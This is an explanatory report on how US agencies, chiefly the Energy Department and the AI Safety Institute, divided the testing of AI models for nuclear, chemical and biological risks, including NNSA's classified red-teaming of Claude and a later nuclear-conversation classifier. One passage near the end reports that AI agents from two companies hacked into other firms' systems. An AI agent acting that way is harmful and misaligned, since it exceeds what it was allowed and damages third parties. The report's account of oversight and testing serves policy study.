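# Executive Order 14110, the Department of Energy and the Los Alamos–OpenAI Study

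## What the 2023 executive order asked the Department of Energy to do

On 10 July 2024 Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, announced a study with OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, on how much an AI model helps people do biological laboratory work. Its news release presented the study as support for an executive order on AI that President Joe Biden had signed the previous October (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2024).

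An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies, and a later president can revoke it. The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), dated 30 October 2023, covers subjects including visas, tenant screening and robocalls. At a March 2024 hearing, transcribed in the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024), the Democratic congressman Gerald Connolly counted more than 100 actions for more than 50 agencies. The order assigned a few of these to the Department of Energy, including one in section 4.1(b) on testing AI models for dangerous capabilities.

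The Department of Energy (DOE) handles energy policy, funds much of the country's physical science and maintains the nuclear weapons stockpile. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency inside DOE, runs the weapons programme. DOE also has 17 national laboratories, which are federally owned research sites usually operated by contractors. One of them, Los Alamos, dates from 1943 and was home to the Manhattan Project and the first atomic bomb (ETCentric, *OpenAI Teams with Los Alamos for Frontier Model Research*, 2024). The contractor Triad National Security now manages it for NNSA.

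CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. Officials use the term for both the weapons and the threat that someone will build or use them. AI adds to the threat if a model helps people do what they otherwise could not. Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much better people do a task with the model than with other resources, such as the internet alone. A model that repeats a textbook procedure gives little uplift to anyone who can find the textbook.

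The case for giving this work to a weapons department is strongest for nuclear weapons. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, a survey by Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) for the Institute for Law & AI, explains that the Atomic Energy Act prohibits the disclosure of "Restricted Data" about these weapons. An AI company's own testers can ask a model about weapon design, but without clearance they cannot know whether the answer is right, and people who do know may not tell them. DOE employs people who can judge the answer. It also has supercomputers, and Los Alamos has a Bioscience Division, which OpenAI (2024) named as its partner. In its release, the laboratory credits DOE with "the unique data, leadership computing and workforce" for the job. The laboratory is promoting itself, but the nuclear part of its claim is hard to dispute. The biological part is weaker,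 since universities, companies and other departments also have biologists and laboratories.

### Section 4.1(b), clause by clause

Section 4.1(b) gave the Secretary of Energy 270 days, until 26 July 2024, to develop and implement a plan for building DOE's "AI model evaluation tools and AI testbeds". An evaluation tool is typically a set of questions or tasks with a way of scoring what the model does. Section 3(ff) defines a testbed as a facility or mechanism equipped for "rigorous, transparent, and replicable testing". The Secretary had to coordinate with other Sector Risk Management Agencies (the departments that each look after part of the country's critical infrastructure), but only where the Secretary thought it appropriate.

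The 270-day deadline is less strict than it looks, because the department had to implement its plan only "to the extent permitted by law and available appropriations". The duty to develop the plan had no such condition. Since only Congress can appropriate money, a department with a finished plan and no new money on 26 July 2024 could fairly claim to have complied. The wording applies the deadline to implementation as well, but nobody could sensibly expect a whole testing programme to be built and running nine months after the order was signed.

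The tools also had to be able to assess "near-term extrapolations of AI systems' capabilities". DOE therefore needed tasks hard enough for models that nobody had built yet, because a test can't be used to tell a dangerous model from a merely good one once every new model scores close to the maximum. Biden left the department to decide how near "near-term" is.

The order required the Secretary of Energy, at a minimum, to develop tools to evaluate whether AI can generate outputs that may represent threats or hazards in six areas: nuclear, nonproliferation (the spread of nuclear weapons), biological, chemical, critical infrastructure and energy security. DOE's instruction to build biological tests comes solely from the word "biological" in this list. The list omits radiological threats, the R in CBRN, but the words "at a minimum" left the Secretary free to add them.

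The six areas in section 4.1(b) describe a model's *outputs*, so a tool that scores what a model writes would satisfy the wording. Measuring uplift, by contrast, requires people who work with the model and a comparison, either with people who work without it or with participants' own earlier performance. A study with human participants therefore provides evidence that section 4.1(b) does not strictly require, but it does not by itself provide the reusable tools the section calls for.

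The fourth sentence restricts the work to a single purpose, "guarding against these threats". This restriction matters at a weapons laboratory. A collection of dangerous questions with verified answers would be useful to an attacker, and a department that designs warheads might find its own uses for a model that is good at weapons physics. The same sentence also requires DOE to develop "model guardrails", meaning measures such as a filter that blocks a hazardous answer. DOE therefore had to reduce the risks as well as measure them, which is difficult when private companies own the leading models and DOE cannot alter them without the companies' cooperation.

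Finally, the Secretary had to consult private AI laboratories, academia, civil society and third-party evaluators "as appropriate", and to use existing solutions, presumably so that DOE would not rebuild what others already had. The instruction to use existing solutions appears twice in the paragraph, but only once with the qualifier "where possible".

A partnership with OpenAI fits the consultation clause in section 4.1(b) easily. But that section did not require companies to give DOE access to their models, and it did not require DOE to publish its plan or results. Section 5.2(g)(i), by contrast, directed the Secretary of Energy to issue a public report on AI and the electricity grid.

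### What went to other departments

Section 4.1(b) was one of several assignments on dangerous capabilities, and DOE advised on most of the others. The dates below are counted from 30 October 2023.

| Section | Lead department | Task | DOE's part | Due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1(a) | Commerce, through NIST | Guidelines for safe AI and for red-teaming | Coordination | 26 July 2024 |
| 4.1(b) | Energy | Plan for evaluation tools and testbeds | Lead | 26 July 2024 |
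| 4.2(a) | Commerce | Reports from AI companies | Adviser on which models count | 28 January 2024 |
| 4.4(a)(i) | Homeland Security | Evaluation of AI misuse for CBRN threats | Adviser | 27 April 2024 |
| 4.4(a)(ii) | Defense | Contract for a National Academies study of biosecurity | None | 27 February 2024 |

Section 4.4(a) of Biden's order made the Secretary of Homeland Security responsible for evaluating how AI could be misused to create CBRN threats, with "a particular focus on biological weapons". The secretary had to consult experts from DOE, private AI laboratories, academia and outside evaluators, then send the president a report assessing which types of model might present CBRN risks and recommending how to regulate their training, deployment, publication or use. DOE's job was to build the evaluation tools, not to answer these policy questions. Oddly, the assessment was due three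 months before the plan for those tools.

The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, a private body that advises the government on science, had a broader assignment. Their study was to cover how AI can increase or reduce biosecurity risks, and how training models on biological data that the government holds or funds could affect national security.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and standards, and from 2023 it housed the new AI Safety Institute. Under section 4.1(a), it led work on guidelines for red-teaming, which is structured testing that tries to make a system produce harmful or faulty behaviour. It also had to start work on benchmarks for harmful capabilities, including those related to biosecurity, and help make testbeds available in coordination with DOE. The two departments' work therefore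 overlapped on testbeds and biology. The clearest distinction in the text is that NIST's guidelines were meant for developers to use on their own models, while the tools in section 4.1(b) were to be DOE's own.

Section 4.2 applies to companies that develop "dual-use foundation models", which section 3(k) defines. Such a model is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and works across many contexts. It also performs at a high level, or could easily be modified to do so, on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The definition's first example is a model that substantially lowers "the barrier of entry for non-experts" to CBRN weapons. This describes uplift for novices, although the definition does not use the word "uplift". A model with safeguards still meets the definition, because a user may get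 around them.

The reporting duty used training compute as a proxy for a model's capabilities, since nobody can be sure what a model can do before testing it. Until Commerce set its own criteria, the duty covered any model that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Developers had to report their training plans, how they protected their models' parameters, and their red-team results. Until NIST issued guidance, those were the results of any tests the company had run on certain risks, including whether its model made biological weapons easier for non-state actors to obtain. A company that had not run such tests had no results to report. Commerce was to require companies to send the reports to "the Federal Government," and no clause sends them on to DOE.

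### Whether the order "tasks" the laboratories

OpenAI wrote in its announcement that the order "tasks" DOE's national laboratories with helping to evaluate frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, including their "biological capabilities". Los Alamos described the laboratories as "entrusted to help evaluate" these models.

Neither statement matches the order's text. Section 4 assigns its duties to the Secretary of Energy and names no laboratory. The words "frontier model" do not appear in the order, and the phrase "17 National Laboratories" appears only once, in section 5.2(g)(v), which directs the Secretary to establish an office to coordinate the development of AI and other emerging technologies across DOE.

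No other part of the order gives the laboratories a mandate to test models for dangerous capabilities. In the rest of section 4, the Secretary advises on screening orders for synthetic DNA and on the security risks of releasing federal data. Section 5.2(b) is about training 500 researchers. Section 5.2(g)(iv) calls for partnerships with industry that use DOE's computers and testbeds to build models for science, energy and national security. Sections 6 to 13 mention the Secretary by title three times: as a partner in funding a privacy research network (9(c)(i)), as a collaborator on a global AI research agenda (11(c)(ii)), and as a member of the White House AI Council (12(c)(xi)).

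The announcements' reading of the order is reasonable, since DOE's scientists work at the laboratories and a Secretary told to build tests for nuclear and biological threats would naturally turn to them. But it overlooks that Biden gave the task to the Secretary, who could pass it to Los Alamos, another laboratory or several at once. Showing that the OpenAI study carried out section 4.1(b) would require evidence that the Secretary's plan included the study, which an announcement made sixteen days before the plan was due does not provide.

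### Legal force and the objections

Section 4.1(b) needs little legal support because it is a president's instruction to a member of his own cabinet and orders no private person to do anything. Under the usual limits in section 13, the order does not affect any authority that a department has by law, its implementation depends on applicable law and appropriations, and it creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government. If DOE had missed its July deadline, nobody could have sued under the order, and any pressure would have had to come from the White House.

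Section 4.2 was the contested part because it applied to private companies. Biden based it on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president influence domestic industry for national defence. Bloomberg Law's *Biden's AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) named OpenAI, Microsoft and Google among the companies that would have to make disclosures.

Nancy Mace, the Republican who chaired the March 2024 hearing, called this use of the act "quite frankly, illegal". She argued that the act exists to secure critical goods in war or emergency, that the country was not at war, and that the new powers would never lapse because AI is not going away. Twenty state attorneys general had already written to the Commerce Department that the act lets the government promote production, not police a new technology. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market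 think tank, told the same hearing that Biden had turned a law for encouraging production into a means of curtailing it. The Washington Times (2024) reported that Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute objected to the whole order, calling it the longest regulatory executive order in history and more like an act of Congress. Mace also warned, citing John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution, that a government file on every advanced AI project would be a target list for foreign spies.

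According to AllSides' *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order* (2024), the administration answered that AI's threat to national security justified using the act. That mostly asserts the conclusion rather than arguing for it. Connolly offered a political defence, saying that Republican-invited witnesses at an earlier hearing had praised the order as a good first step, though they wanted Congress to take the next one.

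Bullock and colleagues give the better legal reply. They consider it legally dubious to argue that the Defense Production Act covers only production, or that AI presents no national emergency. The order does not name a provision of the act, but its phrase "information, reports, or records" echoes section 705, which lets the president collect information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". Commerce has long used that power to survey industries, including the AI sector in 1994. Congress has also repeatedly widened the act's definition of national defence, which now includes homeland security and critical infrastructure protection. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, also distinguishes Biden's use of the act to gather information from the much stronger power in the act's Title I to compel companies.

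The reply seems right on the narrow point, since a power to collect information does not depend on whether the government is boosting production. Mace's complaint about duration is harder to answer, because an industry survey ends, while section 4.2 required companies to report "on an ongoing basis". Nobody had sued by July 2024, nine months after the order, so no court had ruled on the question.

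The dispute over the Defense Production Act mostly did not affect DOE, because section 4.1(b) does not rely on that law and would have stood if a court had struck down section 4.2. The department's main constraint was funding.

### Revocation and what survived it

Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. It is item (ggg) in the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which revoked 78 Biden orders and memoranda, by Trump's count in the White House's *Executive Order 14236* (2025).

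From that day the Secretary of Energy no longer had a duty under section 4.1(b) to carry out a plan, build tools for the six areas or consult anybody. Commerce was no longer instructed to collect reports from AI companies, but it kept the underlying power. Section 705 is a statute, and a 2012 order that is not on Trump's list authorizes Commerce to use it.

Revocation also did not automatically cancel what agencies had already done. Trump told his domestic and economic policy advisers to review those actions and to rescind, replace or amend them "as appropriate". Three days later, in the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), he set up a separate review for AI. His advisers were to identify anything done under Biden's order that might obstruct the new policy of sustaining and enhancing "America's global AI dominance", and agency heads were then to suspend, revise or rescind it, or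 propose doing so. The National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order's Revocation Remains Uncertain* reported at the time that the full effect was "still being assessed".

Some related measures had separate legal standing. Section 4.8 of Biden's order called for a National Security Memorandum on AI, which he issued in October 2024. Trump put it under review with all of Biden's other National Security Memoranda instead of revoking it immediately. The national emergency over cyberattacks, which Biden had invoked to justify new rules for cloud computing companies, dates from 2015. Trump told Congress in March 2025 that it was continuing, in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025).

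DOE's powers over nuclear weapons, its laboratories and its research come from Congress, and Biden's order did not change them. So the department could keep testing AI models after January 2025 if it had the money and wanted to. Testing whether a model helps people build nuclear weapons also did not obviously hinder American dominance in AI.

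## How the Energy Department and the AI Safety Institute divided the testing

Biden's order gave DOE and NIST overlapping work on testbeds and biology. The AI Safety Institute (AISI) widened the overlap because it was meant to test advanced models directly as well as write guidance for others. The order does not mention such an institute. Commerce set it up inside NIST at the direction of Biden and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, according to the Department of Energy's *Memorandum of Understanding* with Commerce. In 2025 a later secretary changed AISI's name and duties without asking Congress, which was possible because no statute had created it.

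### The agreement between the two departments

DOE and Commerce set out how they intended to cooperate in a memorandum of understanding (MOU). Geraldine Richmond, DOE's under secretary for science and innovation, signed it on 22 July 2024, four days before the department's plan under section 4.1(b) was due. Jill Hruby signed as head of NNSA, the department's nuclear weapons agency, and NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, signed for Commerce on 22 August. The MOU cites the provisions of Biden's order on testbeds and privacy research, but not section 4.1(b). DOE entered into it under the act that founded the department, and Commerce under NIST's statutes, so Trump's revocation of the order did not end it.

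Paragraph 5 divides the work. DOE intends to lead classified and unclassified evaluations of AI models for nuclear and radiological threats. For chemical and biological threats, DOE intends to "perform" rather than lead classified and unclassified evaluations, before and after a model's release. Commerce intends to lead unclassified evaluations for effects on national security, public safety, the economy and society. Examples include chemical, biological and cyber threats, autonomy (a model acting without human direction) and loss of control.

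The division of responsibility is clear for nuclear testing but confused for biological testing. Commerce leads the unclassified biological tests, though DOE may also perform them, and the MOU names no leader for the classified ones. Presumably DOE leads those by default, since Commerce does not intend to do any. The MOU also does not define "lead". If a DOE laboratory and AISI tested the same model and disagreed, no clause would settle whose result counted.

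Commerce would also lead negotiations with AI companies for access to their models, on behalf of both departments. Companies would not have to negotiate twice, but DOE would depend on the terms Commerce gets. However, a general clause leaves each department free to work with any other public or private body, so DOE could still approach a company itself.

DOE would tell Commerce which testbeds were available, including supercomputers and classified cloud systems, and make its "best effort" to accommodate requests to use them. Commerce staff with security clearances and a need to know could learn the results of classified tests. Staff from the national laboratories would take part "at the direction of DOE or NNSA", so Los Alamos could not choose its own role under the MOU.

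The MOU creates no legal obligations and moves no money or staff, and each department pays its own costs. It runs for five years, to August 2029, unless either department leaves earlier with 30 days' notice. Its two coordinators, Helena Fu at DOE and Elizabeth Kelly at AISI, were to meet at least once a year. The MOU allowed them to meet much more often, but once a year is a low minimum for a field in which companies release major models every few months.

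The departments intended to announce the MOU within 30 days of signing it but took 69. The Department of Energy published the announcement, *DOE and Commerce Department Sign Memorandum of Understanding* (2024), on 30 October 2024, the first anniversary of the order. The announcement's "key focus areas" include classified evaluations of chemical and biological risks, the category without a named lead.

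Los Alamos and OpenAI had announced their study on 10 July, twelve days before Richmond signed the MOU and six weeks before Locascio did. AISI had no agreement with OpenAI at that point either. It announced one on 29 August, along with a similar agreement with Anthropic. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* says each agreement lets AISI receive major new models before and after their public release. The announcement names the UK's AI Safety Institute as a partner in giving the companies feedback but does not mention DOE, even though NIST had signed the MOU a week earlier.

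The two departments had not yet agreed on a channel, so Los Alamos did not bypass one. If the laboratory and OpenAI had waited until September, their study would have fallen under an unclear part of the MOU. DOE could perform a biological evaluation, but Commerce would lead if the work was unclassified and would also lead any negotiation over special access to OpenAI's models.

### From intentions to instructions

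Biden formally ordered agencies to act on these intentions on 24 October 2024, in the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or NSM-25. Section 3.3(c) made AISI the companies' "primary United States Government point of contact" for voluntary testing. It required Commerce to build a lasting capability to lead unclassified tests of AI models before their release, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and autonomy. It explicitly excluded nuclear risk, which it left to DOE.

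Section 3.3(f) directed DOE, acting mainly through NNSA, to seek the ability to test models rapidly for nuclear and radiological risks. This required computers that could run both classified and unclassified tests, including tests that use Restricted Data. DOE also had to create and regularly update automated evaluations, build an interface for human red-teamers, and work out the technical and legal means of moving a company's model into a secure facility. A company's model is among its most valuable secrets, and the company has to hand over a copy, or some protected form of access, before anyone can test it with classified questions.

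NNSA then had to complete an initial evaluation of a frontier model within 30 days of receiving it at an appropriate classification level. It was to test the model largely as delivered and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of data). Fine-tuning can improve a model's performance on a specialised task or weaken its safeguards, so testing only the original model may understate the risk.

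In Section 3.3(g), on chemical and biological threats, Biden asked for preparations before tests. DOE, the Department of Homeland Security and AISI were to write a roadmap for classified evaluations. The roadmap had to include safeguards so that nobody would misconstrue the work as "offensive capability development", since a government's secret research into whether AI can help someone make a pathogen could look like weapons research to another government. DOE also had to set up a pilot project with the expertise and facilities for classified tests.

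| Task in NSM-25 | Responsible | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Capability to test for nuclear and radiological risks | DOE, mainly through NNSA | 21 February 2025 |
| Initial nuclear and radiological evaluation of a frontier model | DOE | 22 April 2025 |
| Preliminary tests of at least two unreleased frontier models | AISI | 22 April 2025 |
| Roadmap for classified chemical and biological tests | DOE, Homeland Security and AISI | 22 May 2025 |
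| Pilot project for those tests | DOE | 21 July 2025 |
| First yearly assessment of nuclear and radiological results | DOE | 21 July 2025 |

All of these dates fell after Trump took office, but he had not yet revoked NSM-25, so the deadlines were still formally in force. Outsiders would have trouble checking whether the agencies met them. DOE's yearly assessment was to go to the president through his national security adviser, and the roadmap was to go to the adviser, but NSM-25 did not require anyone to publish either document. A lack of public documents would therefore be weak evidence that DOE had missed a deadline.

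### One new model, three tests

While the MOU and NSM-25 are both in force, a company that offers the government an unreleased model deals with AISI, which negotiates access for itself and for DOE.

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Energy Department, does the nuclear test. It has 30 days from when it receives the model at a suitable classification level, so time spent arguing over security arrangements does not count. The AI Safety Institute does not lead this test, even when it is unclassified, but the Energy Department must share the results with it within 30 days of finishing. The institute might therefore not learn of a nuclear problem until 60 days after NNSA received the model. Since all the testing is voluntary, the company may have released the model by then.

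AISI leads the unclassified biological test. It might, for example, give the model a published laboratory procedure, have it find the mistake, and compare the model's answers with those of biologists. DOE's scientists could help, or DOE could run its own test, as it is expected to do under the MOU. The two agencies' duties overlap most clearly here. Two federal teams could ask the same model much the same questions, which would be a useful check if they talked to each other but otherwise wasteful.

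DOE would most likely run the classified biological test, because it performs such evaluations under the MOU and provides the facilities under NSM-25. Homeland Security would supply threat information and help interpret the results. But NSM-25 assigns the task of advancing these evaluations to "the United States Government" rather than to a single agency.

If any of these tests found that the model could significantly harm public safety, AISI would be the main channel for telling the company, even if another agency had made the finding. This works smoothly for unclassified results, but for a nuclear result, both AISI and the company would need staff with the right clearances.

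The reporting rule may also apply to the Los Alamos study. It covers "all agencies that conduct or fund safety testing", which would include DOE. But the rule appears in a paragraph about cyber, nuclear and radiological risks, so DOE could argue that it did not apply to biology.

### A taskforce for the overlaps

On 20 November 2024, AISI created the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it chaired. The first members came from DOE, the Defense Department, Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes the taskforce as a way to implement NSM-25. The members were to develop evaluation methods and benchmarks together and carry out joint risk assessments and red-teaming exercises. Their subjects included radiological and nuclear security, biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

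DOE brought ten of its 17 laboratories to the taskforce. The Department of Energy's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024) lists them, including Los Alamos and the other two nuclear weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. Four months after announcing its own arrangement with OpenAI, Los Alamos had joined a group that AISI chaired. Neither announcement mentions the OpenAI study, and membership does not show that the study became part of the taskforce's programme.

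TRAINS continued after the administration that created it left office. In a May 2026 update, NIST reported that the taskforce had continued to grow and included participants from more than ten agencies.

### The division under Trump

On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that AISI would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) calls the new body "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". CAISI kept much of AISI's testing job and would still be industry's primary contact in government for testing, as NIST (2025) told its advisory committee. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), Lutnick wanted it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". He also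 asked it to look for malign foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems.

Lutnick's examples don't include nuclear risk, which fits the split in NSM-25. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 kept a similar pattern, in which CAISI would lead evaluations of frontier models for national security risks and work with agencies that had the relevant expertise. For the first year and a half of Trump's term, the division of labour looked much as Biden had left it, except that the AI Safety Institute was now called CAISI.

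An executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, changed the presidential instructions by calling for classified benchmarks of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", and developers may volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such models to other trusted partners. The order gives Commerce a consulting role through NIST and does not name DOE. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the order's assessments may build on CAISI's existing evaluations.

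Days later, Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded and replaced NSM-25. The White House's accompanying *Fact Sheet* (2026) says Biden's memorandum imposed "ideological mandates" and encouraged dependence on single vendors. Neither criticism applies to a test for nuclear weapons knowledge, although the first may refer to AISI's optional tests for discrimination and bias.

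The new memorandum directs DOE to help plan secure computing facilities, work with companies to protect their models from theft, share data and models with other agencies, and apply AI to national security through the Genesis Mission, the administration's AI-for-science programme. The public text does not instruct anyone to test models for nuclear, chemical or biological risks, and Trump did not address it to the Commerce Department. He also ordered a classified annex within 90 days, which might cover testing models for nuclear risks. Publicly, DOE no longer has an explicit presidential duty to do this testing, but it kept its laboratories and legal powers.

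The 2024 MOU also seems to still be in effect. It is an agreement between departments, so renaming AISI does not affect it, and it does not depend on NSM-25. Bennet (2026), in *NIST, DOE Office of Science Sign MOU to Advance AI Efforts*, describes it alongside a newer agreement and gives no sign that either party has withdrawn.

NIST announced that newer agreement, which is with DOE's Office of Science rather than NNSA, on 4 August 2026. It covers the use of AI in biotechnology, quantum science and materials research under the Genesis Mission. NIST does not mention testing models for dangerous capabilities in its announcement, so the agreement supplements the 2024 division without revising it. DOE also works with the developers directly. Its *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the department's partners in the mission.

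Meanwhile the civilian side weakened. By October 2026 CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that uses "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. One director was appointed in April and lost the job within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. Former officials told the AP that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House.

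The centre still works on chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a benchmark that should help agencies judge the risks of models in chemistry. However, a private partner, Scale AI, published it.

DOE did not visibly gain from the White House's response to AI hacking. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems. Trump responded with a voluntary accord under which companies agreed to work with independent auditors, and in October with a "Super Intelligence Force". The Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* lists leaders from national intelligence, the Federal Trade Commission, the Department of War and the federal personnel office, but none from DOE or Commerce. Leaving out DOE is understandable,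 since rogue hacking is closer to the NSA's expertise than to NNSA's. DOE may also have a role that outsiders cannot see, since CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the rules for testing models under the June order were still confidential.

### Which agency should do the testing

One argument for a civilian standards body is that testing is voluntary, and companies have more reason to hand over an unreleased model to a body that specialises in measurement and does not build weapons. Such a body can also cover risks that have little to do with DOE's traditional work, such as loss of control, and can publish its methods for others to check. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national security matter favours secrecy and overshadows consumer protection,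 privacy and civil rights. When test results are secret, the public has little to rely on except trust in the institution, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that nobody should accept AI's high-stakes outputs purely on "institutional faith".

These are good arguments for an institution that the United States only partly has. CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Being in a civilian department has not ensured that it keeps publishing or stays at a distance from the White House. Some people quoted by the Associated Press think closer ties to Trump could bring the centre more prominence and money. They might, but a tester that needs the president's favour will find it harder to report that an American model is dangerous when he wants American models to dominate.

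The case for DOE rests on the resources it already has, especially its nuclear experts with security clearances. Its laboratories ran four of the world's ten fastest supercomputers when the two departments signed the MOU. Its scientific staff and facilities would also be harder to dismantle than a small office like the AI Safety Institute, which the commerce secretary can rename.

For biology, though, DOE's secrecy can be a drawback. Much useful testing doesn't require secret information, and classifying it would keep the results from university scientists and foreign partners who could find mistakes. DOE also has an interest in the companies' success because it wants their models for the Genesis Mission. Commerce has a similar conflict because part of its purpose is to promote American business, so moving the work between departments would not remove the problem.

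Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, favoured DOE for the testing in 2025. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would set up an evaluation programme in the department and require developers of the most advanced systems to take part. That requirement would be a bigger change than the choice of department, because companies can decline government testing under the MOU, NSM-25 and Trump's June 2026 order. Congress could give either department the power to require testing. Without that power, DOE's advantages in staff and computers are useful only when a company cooperates.

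A sensible division would keep nuclear tests at DOE, give unclassified biological work and dealings with companies to a properly funded civilian body, and name one agency to lead classified biological work. The division the two departments wrote down in 2024 is close to this, but it did not provide the funding or name the lead agency.

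## What the Energy Department did with its instructions

DOE's plan for evaluation tools and testbeds was due on 26 July 2024. That day the White House published *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024), a list of finished work with a short entry for DOE. According to the entry, the department had "developed and expanded" its testbeds and evaluation tools and was using the testbeds to check models for risks to critical infrastructure, energy security and national security.

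The entry does not mention the plan Biden had asked for, and no public copy has turned up. DOE may well have written one. Nobody had told the department to publish it, and parts of a plan for testing models on weapons questions would have to stay secret. But the only public evidence that DOE met its deadline is its own report to the White House. By October the White House (2024) was claiming that agencies had completed all of the order's more than one hundred first-year actions on schedule, which suggests that it defined "completed" loosely.

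The U.S. Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Testbeds at DOE* describes dedicated testbed systems at seven national laboratories, from single processors to machines with hundreds of nodes. Most exist to try out new chips, and DOE had been building such systems for decades before the order. They can also host red-teaming, because the larger ones have enough computing power to run big models and some can hold classified data. DOE says it works with other agencies on testing for risks that include weapons of mass destruction and cyber attacks, but it doesn't name a model it has tested, describe a test or give a result.

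Section 4.1(b) called for evaluation tools as well as testbeds, but DOE has published plenty about its computers and almost nothing about the questions it puts to models. In September slides for a scientific advisory committee, the U.S. Department of Energy's *DOE's Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies* (2024), it listed model evaluation for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats as part of its work under the order. A month later, the White House claimed only that DOE had used its tools to test models' risk to nuclear security. That claim appeared in a list meant to publicize what agencies had done, so the White House would probably have mentioned biological tests if DOE had finished any that it could discuss publicly.

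### An office and an unfunded initiative

DOE's clearest piece of finished work is the Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies, which it opened six weeks after Biden signed the order that called for it (*DOE Launches New Office to Coordinate Critical and Emerging Technology*, 2023). The director, Helena Fu, also became DOE's chief AI officer. The office coordinates work across the laboratories and does not test models itself. It remained after Trump revoked the order; DOE listed it in its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025) eight months later, and Fu was still on the *Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies* web page in April 2026.

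The department also proposed a bigger initiative, Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology (FASST). Deputy Secretary David Turk announced it on 7 May 2024, describing a model like ChatGPT that "speaks physics and chemistry". According to Axios' *DOE aims to move "FASST" on AI with sweeping new initiative* (2024), the president's budget requested $455 million. Divyansh Kaushik of the consultancy Beacon Global Strategies told Axios that DOE would arguably need tens of billions over five years.

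On 16 July, DOE published a roadmap (U.S. Department of Energy, *DOE Announces Roadmap for New Initiative for Artificial Intelligence*, 2024) that promised AI-ready data, new supercomputers and scientific models. These would also give "insight into properties of AI systems at scale" and so help with safety. But Dabbs pointed out in *DOE proposes AI to accelerate energy research* (2024) that Congress would have to fund all of this.

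Congress did not authorize FASST. A Senate bill would have given it $2.4 billion a year for five years, Utility Dive reported. Senators Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski introduced the bill on 10 July 2024, coincidentally the day Los Alamos announced its study with OpenAI. DOE's slides still called FASST "proposed" in September. Manchin reported the bill out of committee on 21 November (U.S. Senate, 2024), weeks before that Congress ended, and there is no record of it going further.

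According to the White House's October list, DOE had $68 million for AI in scientific research and $13 million for VoltAIc, a project to speed up energy permits. There is no public figure for funding for the evaluation tools in section 4.1(b).

### Testing Claude for nuclear weapons knowledge

In April 2024, before the July deadline, NNSA staff began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). They worked in a top-secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model. Specialists with clearance could judge answers that Anthropic's own staff could not. A pilot programme running to February 2025 also let them test the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

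The red-teaming is the best public evidence that DOE carried out section 4.1(b) in at least one area. Axios reported in May 2024 that NNSA was red-teaming models as part of the executive order. Wendin Smith, a senior NNSA official, later described the purpose as testing AI's ability to "generate outputs that could potentially represent nuclear or radiological risks", which is nearly the order's wording.

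Anthropic did not disclose what NNSA found, so the public doesn't know how many questions the testers asked, whether Claude 3 Sonnet got any of the dangerous ones right, or whether its successor did better.

Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that Anthropic and the Department of Energy announced a classifier on 21 August 2025. The program sorts conversations into categories, somewhat as a spam filter sorts email, to find people seeking help with nuclear weapons.

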